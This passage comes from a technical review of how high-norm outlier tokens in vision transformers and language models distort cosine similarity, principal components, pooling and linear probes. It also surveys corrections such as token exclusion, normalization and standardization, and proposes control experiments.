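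Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust. The next table gives the similarity between the patch averages of two images in two cases. In the first, each image has six outliers and their ordinary patches have nothing in common, so the similarity should be 0. In the second, the ordinary patches have the same average direction, but one image has no outliers and the other has 12, so the similarity should be 1.

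| Treatment | Unrelated images | Same content, 0 and 12 outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Subtract the average over many images | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Rescale each patch to norm 1 before averaging | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Leave the outliers out | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without a correction, the matching pair is hard to distinguish from the unrelated pair. Subtracting the average fixes the first case but makes the second worse, because an image with few outliers and an image with many then lie on opposite sides of the centre.

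Outliers distort principal components more. The difference between outliers and other patches accounts for about 72% of the variance across the 256 patches, so the first component separates these two groups. Researchers often colour patches by their leading components to show what a model distinguishes, but here such a map would mainly show where the outliers are.

Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens is even riskier than averaging, because an outlier's large coordinates enter the result undiluted. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes this sensitivity, but maximum pooling gave the best results on two of its three text classification tasks. The last token alone did best on the third, so no pooling method is a safe default.

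### Distorted similarities in language models

Researchers found this problem in language models before they studied it in vision transformers. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine similarity between two tokens into one term per coordinate, $u_iv_i/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs. In layer 11 of the language model XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed 99.6% of the average similarity, which was 0.98. When they removed one coordinate from the last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones, so the removal largely changed which pairs looked alike.

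First-position tokens in GPT-2 were outliers. In layers 2 to 11, pairs of these tokens had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs from other positions.

Timkey and van Schijndel judged each correction by how well the resulting similarities between words matched human ratings. Standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) worked best. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary a lot. Replacing values with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing.

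Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how far one long token can dominate. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token and $R$ the total squared norm of the others. The largest singular value of the matrix of tokens then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. With one outlier of the invented image in place of the first token, the other five line up with it, and the bound gives at least 71% of the total squared norm.

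In Llama 3 8B, they removed the feed-forward output that gives the BOS token its large norm. The entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few directions dominate, then stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They interpret the low entropy as the model compressing its representation in the middle layers, and suggest that this is why linear probes do best there. But one dominant token is enough to lower the entropy, even if the other tokens remain as varied as before. Their finding that $\alpha R$ is small next to $M$ supports this second explanation. Computing the entropy without the BOS token would distinguish between the two.

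*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), a small study, had the same problem. Averaging all the tokens of a word or phrase gave a cosine similarity near 1.000 for practically any pair, including random ones. Leaving out the first position solved this, but two standard measures of similarity between models still gave absurd results for Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. On one of them, centred kernel alignment, the untrained models scored about 0.81 and the trained ones 0.01. Comparing which items are nearest neighbours in each model gave the expected order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for trained models and about 0.05 for untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few large coordinates, which is plausible but untested. Such coordinates can also distort the nearest-neighbour comparison, because a coordinate that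 dominates the distances also determines which neighbours are nearest.

### Choosing a correction

Excluding tokens is the simplest correction, but a list of special tokens is rarely complete. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probes on 15 vision and 9 language models, excluding CLS, register and BOS tokens before averaging. Their averages therefore still include outlier patches, which count as ordinary content under this rule. They also include the punctuation marks and light words such as "the" and "of" that *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* lists among attention sinks.

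Rescaling each token to norm 1 before averaging doesn't require a list of outlier tokens. Odonnat and colleagues didn't test this rescaling directly, but their language model results are consistent with it helping. At 60% of the model's depth, probes on the residual stream beat the usual final-layer probes by an average of 0.5 points, while probes on the normalized input to the feed-forward step beat them by an average of 2.4 points. Normalization gives every token a similar length, so no token dominates the average, but the model's learned gains could also explain some of the improvement.

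For vision models, the researchers standardized the features before probing. This normalized input was the best place to probe in only 9% of cases, while the hidden layer of the feed-forward step was best in 65%. That layer is generally wider than the residual stream, so its probes have more weights, which may explain part of the advantage.

Coordinates are usually standardized because logistic regression is fitted with a penalty on large weights. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the problem for a residual stream with 2,560 coordinates. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and another of 1, the first needs a weight only a hundredth as large for the same effect, so the penalty on its squared weight is 10,000 times smaller. The probe will then rely more on the first coordinate even when the two are equally informative.

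Outlier tokens can spoil this correction. Suppose one coordinate is 500 on the six outliers and about 2 in size on ordinary patches. Its standard deviation over all patches is 76, so standardizing shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.03 and nearly hides what they encode. It is better to separate the outliers first and compute the means and standard deviations on ordinary patches of the training images.

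For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the model's final layer normalization to final-layer features, because its learned gains shrink the oversized coordinates. Applying it to earlier layers made some tasks worse, so they standardize those features with batch normalization instead. After 150,000 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.2 mIoU on linear segmentation without any remedy for high-norm patches and 53.0 with registers. When inputs are standardized, a small number of outliers may barely affect a probe's overall score.

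Training separate probes for outliers and ordinary patches shows most clearly what each type holds. Both probes need the same number of training tokens, since the invented image has 42 ordinary patches for every outlier. Testing each probe on the other type shows whether the two types encode the label along the same direction. If a probe trained on outliers predicts their position well but one trained on ordinary patches fails on them, the outliers hold position information in a different form from ordinary patches.

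Scaling also matters when the probe reads dictionary features instead of raw activations, as the gains from cosine scoring on language models showed.

### Controls for norm and token type

A probe given only a token's norm measures how well the norm predicts the label. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared such probes on language models with probes on the original activations and on activations rescaled to norm 1. Probes on the rescaled activations did almost as well as probes on the originals, and norm-only probes were close to chance, even in Gemma, where norms vary most. This may not hold for vision transformers with outliers, because their norms depend on the image content. For averaged patches, the equivalent control is a probe given only the number of outliers in the image.

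Another control shuffles labels within each token type, which preserves the link between type and label but removes any other link between token and label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied this control to positions in a language model's reasoning, shuffling labels among hidden states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can succeed only by learning each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For image patches, one would shuffle labels among outliers and, separately, among ordinary patches.

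Some labels are easy to predict from the input itself, so *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that receives only short character sequences from the text. For images, a probe on a patch's average colour could serve as the baseline. If it predicts "sky" as well as a probe on the activations does, the activation probe's success is little evidence of what the model has computed.

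### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is present. In OpenCLIP, Baxevanakis and colleagues' probes identified the class of 69.5% of images from a single outlier token. But a similar OpenCLIP model classified images just as well after Jiang and colleagues replaced its outliers with a fixed attention bias, perhaps because the CLS token already had the same information.

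Oversized coordinates can also dominate a measurement while mattering little to the trained model. Removing them from DINOv3 after training changed its performance little, although suppressing them during training did harm. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions hardly changed.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the activations inside the model and measuring its output. Ro and colleagues trained probes on CLIP after removing groups of features, but the removal changed the probes' input, not the model's computation. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* intervenes inside the model, but it uses a small DINOv2 that may have no true outliers.

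A more direct test would be to train a class probe on outlier tokens from a middle layer of a large DINOv2 model, remove the probe's directions from those tokens, and run the remaining layers. The control would remove random directions of the same total size from the same tokens. If the CLS token's accuracy fell only when the probe's directions were removed, the model would be using class information from its outliers.
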